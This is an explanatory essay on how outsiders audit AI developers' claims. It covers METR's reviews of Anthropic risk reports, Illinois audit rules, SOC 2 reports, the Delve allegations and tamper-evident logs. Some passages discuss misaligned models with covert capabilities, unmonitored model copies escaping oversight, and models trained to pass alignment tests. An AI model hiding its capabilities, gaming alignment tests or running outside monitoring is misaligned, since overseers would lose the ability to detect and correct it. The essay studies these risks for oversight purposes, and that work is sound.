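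Benchmarks can also become less useful once companies have a reason to aim at them. NIST discusses this problem in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on designing tests around an organisation's own goals. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST warns that tuning a system for a particular benchmark may not improve how it performs in the real world. If the bank used the same 200 payslips to test every supplier each year, suppliers would soon learn what was in them.

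To test the payslip reader, the bank could draw 1,000 payslips at random from recent applications and have two people record the correct income for each. It would fix the scoring rule in advance and run the version Tarnbrook uses, with Tarnbrook's settings and one attempt per payslip. If the reader scored 93%, its true accuracy would plausibly be between about 91% and 95%, which is above the requirement. The bank would need to repeat the test with new payslips whenever the supplier changed the model.

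## What independent reviewers add to the documents

The bank could trust its own test of the payslip reader because it controlled every step. Most readers of AI documentation can't run a test like that. They rely on an outsider who has examined the company's evidence, and they need to know how far they can trust the outsider's verdict.

### Independence, competence and access

A reviewer is *independent* if they have nothing to gain or lose from the result, and *competent* if they can tell good evidence from bad. Their *access* is what the company lets them see and do.

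A reviewer can easily have two of these qualities but lack the third. A former colleague of Tarnbrook's founder might understand credit models and see every file, yet hesitate to report a serious fault. An accounting firm with no ties to Tarnbrook might not notice that the test loans overlapped with the training data. A university group might be expert and impartial but have access only to the published model card.

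Each of these weaknesses makes a reviewer more likely to approve a false claim. In the invented figures below, every reviewer approves 95% of true claims, and the bank starts out 50% confident in Tarnbrook's claim.

| Reviewer | False claims approved | Bank's confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's former colleague | 90% | 51% |
| Accounting firm without AI expertise | 80% | 54% |
| University group with public documents only | 70% | 58% |
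| Independent expert with full access | 20% | 83% |

A high score on one quality doesn't make up for a poor score on another. For example, giving the accounting firm many more files won't help much if it doesn't understand the model.

Developers accept most of this in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues want stricter safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for new ways of paying auditors to make them less dependent on the companies they judge.

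The proposed access for auditors includes the internal workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Developers have legitimate secrets, so a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another suggestion is for AI software to summarise material that the auditors are not allowed to read, though they would need some way to check the summaries.

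### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that indicates how much an audit relied on the developer's own statements and how much of the company it covered.

| Level | What auditors examine | Access | Confidence it supports | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions hold if the company's information is accurate | Yes, as the best of current practice |
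| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well as its systems | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Greater, and about the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Enough to take fewer assumptions on trust | Greater still, though short of ruling out serious deception | No |
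| AAL-4 | The same full range | Enough to detect a company that is trying to deceive its auditors | Auditors can rule out deception that would matter to the result | No |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor all of its staff's use of its most capable model. An AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's description of the monitoring and test the model the developer supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and inspect the monitoring records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be sure that no unmonitored copy was running on undisclosed servers. Nobody yet has a reliable and affordable way to do that without exposing a lot of confidential information.

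Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance by the strength of a conclusion about a stated claim, whereas a higher AAL also requires broader coverage. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer published its change log on time and still know very little about the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier models, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most capable. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or other products and might gain work if audits became common. The proposals would also constrain auditors, because they include a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

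### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports and describes in each review what it could see.

The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and an internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own measurements of what the model could do, which did not depend on Anthropic's account.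 METR considered the evidence clearly presented, but disputed how strong some of the reasoning was and how likely the alignment tests were to reveal a misaligned model.

#### Accepting a conclusion but not the case for it

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how people used the model.

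METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Its earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. If 20 randomly chosen employees answer a survey and none thinks the model could replace a researcher, up to about 14% of all staff could still think it could, by the clean-sample formula used earlier for loan refusals. Employees' opinions are also only indirect evidence of what the model can do.

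Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer would rarely change a conclusion, but such a mistake gives a reader reason to check the other figures. METR's objection to the argument itself was more serious. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which might also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

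An auditor could reach the same kind of verdict at Tarnbrook. Suppose the company claims that underwriters reviewed every refusal and cites its policy as proof. The auditor checks the access logs, re-performs a sample of reviews and finds that the claim is true, but the policy is still poor evidence for it. If the auditor reported only that the claim was true, the bank might accept the policy as sufficient next year.

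METR's later evidence supports the belief that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model. An assessment of how carefully a developer makes decisions should rest on what it knew when it made them.

METR published two versions of this review, one covering the report as METR originally received it and the other covering changes that Anthropic was expected to make afterwards. METR recommends reading the first version. If it had published only the updated review, readers would have found it harder to tell which parts of the argument Anthropic had fixed because an outsider complained.

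#### Working from the internal report alone

In its long section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument from eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

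Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

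A reviewer's reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, because it determines how long the verdict holds. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor needs a new argument. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. A customer who remembers only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily apply the verdict to a model it doesn't cover.

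Access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also changed one of the findings. The examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert outsider with only the public report would probably have been more reassured.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. The critical passages are good evidence that Anthropic did not suppress this review. A veto still weakens a series of favourable reviews as evidence, because readers can't judge the series without knowing whether any reviews went unpublished.

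#### More access, and more redactions

Anthropic announced new arrangements with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions and say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

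On 5 November METR published two documents from a high-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

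These two findings are compatible, because a developer sets an early warning threshold to notice a risk before it becomes high. A government worried about an imminent disaster would care most about the level of risk, while an auditor checking whether Anthropic follows its own policy would care about the threshold, because crossing one may oblige a developer to act. The auditor would also need the right version of the policy, as Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous risk report.

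The companion document is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

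They can't fill the gaps, however. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about what it meant. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, on a question where well-informed people could disagree. No other expert can check that judgement from the published text.

METR also states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which sounds much broader than the categories announced in October. The assessment may have begun under different terms. An auditor relying on the assessment would want to read the agreement.

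### How independent is METR?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

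Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have to stay away from the audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under that standard.

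METR's published criticisms suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. It rejected the case in one report and called the evidence in another far from adequate. Reviewers friendly with the company had little reason to invent those faults. But these reviews can't show whether METR would have been harsher without the social ties, or what it would do if a finding threatened a major product launch. Gyges wrote before the October terms removed the veto. That change answers part of the complaint about authority, though Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

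Independent experts are scarce partly because the field is small. Many of the people who can judge a frontier developer's safety work have worked or lived near others who do it. A developer can reduce the problem by using several reviewers with different ties. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Several reviewers help most when they examine the same claim, because readers can then compare their answers.

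EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. If another organisation can repeat a test, readers depend less on the first reviewer's independence.

### What Illinois will require

METR reviews Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, but from 1 January 2028 Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The engrossed bill, an intermediate version of the Act the governor signed, sets conditions for the auditor's independence, competence and access. The auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts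 in frontier-model safety. It must also get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published.

The developer can protect its secrets by requiring auditors to read material on its premises and by restricting copying and note-taking. These rules are reasonable for some documents, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to keep a record that supports the audit's conclusion. If a regulator later questions the audit, the auditor may have little evidence to support it.

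The Illinois General Assembly lists what the audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and audits
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has named senior staff to run them and given them enough power
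- the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

The bill doesn't define "substantially". Suppose a developer kept 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework, or 95%. It published one change log four days late, and it released one model without the required test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. An auditor could still reasonably conclude that the developer had not substantially complied, because the missing test matters more than most of the other commitments combined. The separate requirement to describe material deviations is therefore more useful to readers than the overall verdict.

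The assessment of internal controls may be the most valuable part of the audit. If an auditor finds that the safety team cannot block a release, that finding is relevant to future releases as well as past ones. The audit need not cover the reporting of safety incidents, because that is in another section of the law.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy redacted under the same rules as its other documents. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and the bill doesn't give them the full report even if they request it. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who has seen both the full evidence and the full report, though the attorney general might obtain more through an investigation.

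The bill lets the developer choose its auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is guaranteed, and critics already accuse some compliance-audit firms of approving reports without testing. The bill sets no waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and it doesn't address social ties of the kind METR disclosed.

### Following a framework and having a good one

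Illinois auditors will mainly assess *adherence*, meaning whether the developer did what its framework and the law required. *Adequacy* is whether the framework is good enough to keep the risk low.

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. A new model scores 55%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor finds a genuine test report with the right date and model version, so the developer has followed its framework.

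To judge adequacy, a reviewer would have to ask why the line is at 60%, whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, and how much a model scoring 55% would actually help a novice. The reviewer might find that the developer followed a dangerous rule perfectly. Conversely, a developer might miss a deadline in an excellent framework by a day and do no harm.

| | Adherence | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
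| Criterion | The developer's own commitments, and the law | A view of how much risk is acceptable and what would reduce it |
| Typical evidence | Test reports, approvals, release dates, records of exceptions | Threat analysis, the quality of tests, the strength of safeguards |
| Would two auditors agree? | Usually, if the commitments are specific | Often not |
| Main danger for readers | The developer promised very little | The verdict depends on the reviewer's opinion |

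In its reviews of the risk reports, METR mostly assesses adequacy, asking whether Anthropic's evidence supports the conclusion that risk is low. It found that a survey was too small and that an argument overlooked partial automation, problems it could not have found with a checklist. Its comment on the early warning threshold is closer to an assessment of adherence.

The Illinois audit covers adequacy to some extent. A developer's framework must describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deploying a model, so the auditor can check that somebody did this review. But the law sets no standard for adequate safeguards, and an auditor who invented one could expect the developer to object that it was never told about it. That objection would have some merit under the accountants' rules for suitable criteria.

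Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to compare its practices with its policies, the applicable rules and the best practice in the industry. Auditors should also be free to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's. An auditor who does both jobs should report separately on whether the developer kept its promises and whether those promises were enough, because the two questions need different evidence and can have different answers.

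### The White House accord

Federal policy relies on pledges. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contained four commitments but no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

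| Deadline | Commitment | What would show that a company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Names, duties and a start date |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The published roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The dated standards |
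| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its pledges | Almost anything, because the companies promise only to try |

As Stan points out, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that announces on 31 December that it has hired an auditor will have shown that it signed a contract, but readers will not yet know what the auditor may see, which claims it will examine or whether it will publish anything.

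The commitment to "hire an external auditor" also doesn't define who qualifies as one. A company could hire a firm that checks only its office security and still claim to have kept the pledge. Anthropic describes the accord as a promise to work with "auditors or evaluators", so it might count METR, whose work differs in several ways from an audit against fixed criteria. Businesses that sell AI audits would profit from a strict definition that matched their own services, which is a reason to discount their complaints about this gap somewhat. But the gap is real, and the companies could close it by publishing the auditor's name, qualifications, scope of work and terms of access.

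Illinois might one day accept a federal scheme in place of its own. Its agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer that declares it will follow that document, and does, counts as complying with the state's law. But the agency may designate only a document that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and the accord's commitments look much too loose to qualify.

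### Are auditors ready?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Developers don't usually make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks verification will eventually be a valuable role for outside groups, and argues that developing standards will require evidence that other people can examine, instead of opaque judgement.

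METR's November assessment illustrates her concern. Two expert teams with deep access were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and the public could not see most of the important parts. An audit certificate based on such evidence would suggest far more certainty than is justified.

Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that requiring audits would lead to better methods and more auditors. Few experts will train to audit frontier models while only a handful of developers invite reviews, and developers have little reason to organise their records for an auditor who may never come. Financial auditing developed partly in this way. From the 1930s, American law required audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, but auditors began watching staff count inventory as standard practice only in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported inventory that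 did not exist.

That history supports both sides. The legal duty created a profession that could learn from its failures, but for several years investors relied on audits that missed an obvious kind of fraud. New York City's hiring law is a more recent warning. It created demand for bias audits but little pressure to publish them.

Cotra's objection is much stronger for adequacy than for adherence. Auditors already know how to check whether a developer ran a promised test before a release, or whether the person named in a policy had the authority to stop a launch. They can start these checks before anyone has worked out how to measure misalignment, as long as nobody presents the results as proof that a model is safe. For adequacy, reviews like METR's seem better suited to current knowledge than a pass or fail, because the reviewer can accept a conclusion, reject the argument for it and explain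 both decisions.

The 13 months between December 2026 and the start of the Illinois audit requirement leave some time to write criteria and train people, though developers may release several generations of models in the meantime. Auditors will then have to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. If developers don't redact too much of these descriptions, other auditors will be able to see which methods found problems and copy those methods.

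## Whether the records are authentic

Reviewers work largely from records that other people made. An Illinois auditor who reads a developer's test report in 2028 will have to decide whether the testers produced it, whether anyone edited it later, and whether the tests happened. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but an auditor with reason to doubt a document must do extra work to resolve the doubt.

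Suppose an entry in Tarnbrook's review log reads "Refusal 18,204 reviewed by R. Osei, 3 March 2026, 14:05." An auditor can ask whether the entry has each of four properties.

| Property | What it means here | How the entry could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Osei made the entry | A manager logged in with Osei's password |
| Unaltered | The entry still reads as Osei left it | Someone later changed "not reviewed" to "reviewed" |
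| Made at the stated time | Osei made it at 14:05 on 3 March | Osei filled in the whole spring's entries in June, a week before the audit |
| True | Osei reviewed the application | Osei clicked "reviewed" without opening the file |

If Osei clicked without looking, the entry is genuine, unaltered and correctly dated, but false. Osei may instead have done every review in the spring but forgotten to log them until June. The log would then describe the reviews correctly but have the wrong dates, and the auditor would need other evidence before trusting it.

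### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Customers rarely see a company's logs. They more often get a certificate or report from a firm that has examined some of them.

ISO writes the ISO/IEC 42001 standard but does not issue certificates. A certification body audits the company's AI management system and issues the certificate, and a national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, which received its own accreditation in May 2025. Unaccredited bodies can also issue certificates, so a reader can look for the accreditation mark and confirm the certificate with the issuer.

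SOC 2 reports come from certified public accountants (CPAs) licensed by US state boards. The American Institute of CPAs writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company must include security but can leave out the others. Software can help with the work but cannot replace the accountant's opinion, according to Mondaq's *SOC 2 isn't a software feature, it's an independent attestation*.

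| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type I report | SOC 2 Type II report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certification body | Licensed CPA firm | Licensed CPA firm |
| Favourable conclusion | The management system meets the standard | The company had put its system in place as described, with suitably designed controls | The controls also operated effectively |
| Time covered | Usually three years, with yearly check-ups | One date | A period, often 3 to 12 months |
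| Left open | How any model behaves | Whether the controls kept working | Anything outside the chosen controls and areas |

A SOC 2 report gives an opinion, which can be unfavourable. Even a report with a favourable opinion may list exceptions, which are cases where a control failed a test. A customer who hears only that a supplier "has a SOC 2 report" should therefore ask to read it.

Neither document contains much information about a particular model. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that ISO/IEC 42001 addresses the management system, not how an AI agent behaves. SOC 2 covers a supplier's general controls. Suppose Tarnbrook has both when it lowers its cut-off and the model's wrongful refusals roughly double. The accountant might confirm that an authorised employee made the change, and the certification body might confirm that the risk committee discussed it. Both could be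 satisfied without the bank knowing about the increase. If Tarnbrook had included processing integrity in its SOC 2 report, the accountant might also have tested whether the software applied the cut-off correctly, but not whether the cut-off was a good one.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA published draft criteria in October 2026 with new points of focus on AI subjects such as model monitoring, training data, prompt manipulation and automated decisions. Points of focus are guidance for applying a criterion, so an auditor doesn't have to address each one. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027 and would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt it early. Until then, a SOC 2 report might not cover any of these subjects.

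### The allegations against Delve

A customer who accepts a SOC 2 report trusts that an accountant tested the controls. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain these reports and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's clients accused it of faking compliance, alleging that no accountant had tested the controls at hundreds of companies (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The case concerns information security, but several of the clients are AI companies, and a vendor could mass-produce AI policies and model documentation in the same way.

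DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform came with evidence already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, three security incidents for a practice exercise and ten standard risks, and that clients could accept all of it with a click. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, which the auditors then signed. According to DeepDelver, a new client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work. The page for the writer's own company allegedly listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, although nobody had carried one out.

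Some of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical stock language, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had identical conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the accusations. The table lists its replies, as reported by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, alongside the records that would help settle each point.

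| Allegation | Delve's reply | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote audit conclusions before the period under review had ended | Delve does not issue reports, and independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions | Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers |
| Delve supplied made-up evidence | The materials were standard templates | Directors' calendars, interviews, the original forms |
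| Delve steered most clients to a few audit firms | Clients can choose their auditor, and the firms are widely used | Contracts, referral payments, the choices clients saw |

The leaked reports can support the claim about wording, because anyone with copies can compare them, but they can't show whether a particular board met or an auditor tested a control. For that, readers depend heavily on DeepDelver, whose anonymity makes it hard to rule out a grudge or a commercial motive. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week. This admission deserves a little more weight because it reflects badly on DeepDelver's own side.

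The allegations remain unproven. The closest thing to an official finding so far seems to be a general one from AICPA's Peer Review Board, which oversees the checks that accounting firms carry out on one another. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that in May the board alerted its reviewers to auditors who neglect the risks of the particular company and so produce the same report, risk assessment, sample sizes and tests as for others. The board calls such work "nonconforming", meaning that it does not meet professional standards, but this doesn't settle whether any auditor of a Delve client fell short of them.

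### Identical wording, perfect results and speed

Identical wording means different things in different parts of a report. The AICPA publishes model text for the auditor's opinion, so honest auditors' opinions look very similar. A shared missing word shows a common source, but an honest firm could have made one typing error in its template and copied it 259 times.

Similarity between reports is much more suspicious in details that should differ between companies, such as the description of the system, the number of staff or the items tested. A report that describes a test of 25 new employees at a company with eight staff is almost certainly wrong.

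The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature of a report suggests that the auditor skipped the tests. As an invented example, suppose a reader is 95% confident that the auditor did the tests, and that 90% of properly tested reports and all untested ones use a stock conclusion. Seeing that conclusion should lower the reader's confidence only to about 94%. If 5% of tested reports and 80% of untested ones share their sample sizes and test descriptions with other clients' reports, seeing that overlap should lower the reader's confidence from 95% to about 54%.

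Templates are acceptable when someone has adapted them to the company. In *SOC Reports* (2026), the accounting firm AAFCPAs accepts them as a starting point but wants controls to reflect a company's own technology and risks. It warns that very broad controls are easy to pass and give little assurance. A reader can test whether a document has been adapted by replacing the company's name with a competitor's. If every sentence could still be true, the document contains almost nothing specific to the company. Tarnbrook's sentence "We manage AI risk responsibly" could be true of a competitor, but its 15% limit on wrongful refusals probably would not be.

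#### When clean results become suspicious

A long series of reports without exceptions may be improbable, even though a single one is unremarkable. Suppose a careful auditor would find at least one exception at 5% of small software companies. The chance of finding none at 200 such companies is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,000, if their results are independent. If the auditor would find exceptions at only 2% of companies, the chance is still under 2%.

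The independence assumption may not hold, because a good compliance platform might block an audit until the client has fixed every visible problem. That would legitimately produce many clean Type I reports. It explains clean Type II reports less convincingly, because fixing a control in June doesn't repair its failures in April. A customer who receives a single report can't see the pattern, but an accreditation body or peer reviewer could look for it by asking each audit firm what share of its reports contain exceptions.

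#### How fast is too fast?

Software can legitimately speed up an audit by reading security settings directly from a company's cloud accounts, sometimes in minutes. Manual testing is harder to speed up. If an auditor tests 80 controls by hand, with 25 items for each and three minutes an item, the work takes 100 hours. An auditor who charges for ten hours needs to explain how the work got done.

DeepDelver writes that Delve promised clients they could become compliant with ten hours of work instead of hundreds. The price reportedly fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the negotiation, with an ISO/IEC 27001 audit and a 200-hour penetration test included. If that account is right, spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid for it at only $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. Delve might have sold the package at a loss to win a customer, but a buyer offered these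 terms should ask who will do the testing.

Software cannot shorten the period that a Type II report covers, because an auditor cannot know on 1 March whether a control will work on 31 March. If the dates are right, this makes the allegation about early conclusions more serious than the one about wording. An innocent explanation would be that someone drafted favourable text as a placeholder and the auditor confirmed it after testing. Investigators could check this by looking for reports whose draft conclusion changed when the auditor found a problem. If they found none among hundreds of reports, the placeholder explanation would be hard to believe.

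### Warnings from the profession

Accountants were worried about such work before DeepDelver's article appeared. CPAs warned in February 2026 that the push for high-volume reports could damage quality and objectivity (Journal of Accountancy, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, 2026). These CPAs also have a commercial reason to object to cheaper competitors, though many of the fast reports come from other CPAs who work with the software vendors.

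A contract between an auditor and a vendor can threaten the auditor's independence if it limits their ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers*. At Tarnbrook, a vendor might collect the review log automatically and show the auditor a green tick for each month. If the auditor can't obtain the log itself, they have to rely on the vendor's assurance that the ticks are right.

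IANS advises companies to ask their platform vendor what the auditor sees and at what stage, and to check five to ten of their own published claims, chosen at random. This check takes little work and can catch a web page full of invented measures, but it can miss smaller problems. By the clean-sample formula, even if ten claims all hold up, about a quarter of the rest could be unsupported.

### Logs that reveal tampering

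Some technical measures make it much harder to change a record unnoticed. They rely on hashes, short codes that change if a file does.

In a *hash-chained log*, the software computes each entry's code from the new record and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry changes every later code. The toy rule in the example below multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the number of reviews that day, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from zero, so Monday's 118 reviews give the remainder of 118 ÷ 97, which is 21. Tuesday's 96 reviews give the remainder of (21 × 10 + 96) ÷ 97, which is 15.

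| Day | Reviews originally logged | Original code | Reviews after tampering | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 118 | 21 | 118 | 21 |
| Tuesday | 96 | 15 | 121 | 40 |
| Wednesday | 109 | 65 | 109 | 24 |

On Wednesday evening, Tarnbrook sends the code 65 to the bank. In June, a manager notices that underwriters missed some reviews on that Tuesday and changes 96 to 121. The auditor recomputes the chain, gets 24 instead of 65, and knows that somebody has changed the log. With this toy rule, the manager could easily find another change that brought the final code back to 65. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are so long that searching for a match by trial and error is impractical.

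The copy at the bank is essential because, if only Tarnbrook held the codes, the manager could replace them with the recomputed ones and hand over a false but consistent log. The auditor also can't use the chain to detect a refusal that nobody logged, so they still need a complete list of refusals from another source.

Now suppose nobody tampered with the log, but underwriters opened only 40 of the 96 files on Tuesday and clicked "reviewed" for the rest. The codes are still 15 and 65, and the bank's check succeeds. The chain proves that Tarnbrook logged 96 reviews and never changed the number, but it provides no evidence that 96 reviews took place.

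Chained logs are still valuable, because a dishonest company has to falsify them before it knows which records an auditor will check. Without them, Tarnbrook could wait for the auditor to choose a month and then alter only that month's records. Staff would have to enter false figures in a chained log every day, and more people would probably have to take part.

#### Signed results

A *digital signature* connects a file to whoever holds a particular secret key. For the payslip reader, an outside tester could sign the results as follows:

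1. The tester computes a hash of the results file.
2. The tester uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the bank both the file and the signature.
3. The bank checks them with the tester's public key, which anyone may have.

If the supplier changes the score from 88% to 93% before the file reaches the auditor, the signature check fails. A successful check shows that someone with the tester's key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show when they signed it, because a signer can enter any date. To prove that the file existed by a certain time, the tester can send its hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time.

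A lazy tester could also write "93%" without running the test, sign it and have it timestamped, and the record would pass all the checks. The signature would at least make it hard for the tester to deny responsibility for the figure later.

#### Attested test environments

An *attested environment* gives stronger evidence that a test took place. It uses a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The procedure might run like this:

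1. The bank and the supplier agree on the test program, the model and the set of payslips, and each keeps the three hashes.
2. The bank sends a new random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old result.
3. The protected area loads the files, computes their hashes and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes, the random number and the score, with a key that the manufacturer installed.
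5. The bank checks the signature and compares the hashes with its own.

The bank then has good evidence that this program tested this model on these payslips and produced this score. If Tarnbrook hashes its deployed model and gets the same value, the bank can also rule out a version swap like the one with Llama 4.

The score can still be false. If the employee who recorded the "correct" incomes copied the model's answers to save time, the model would score 100% and the chip would attest to that score. The supplier might also have run the test 20 times and shown the bank only the best result, unless the supplier and the bank had agreed to log every run in a chain.

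The protection also depends on the chip. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. A supplier testing its own model has the physical access to the machine that this attack requires, so the bank would be safer if someone else ran the computer.

### Records written by the system under audit

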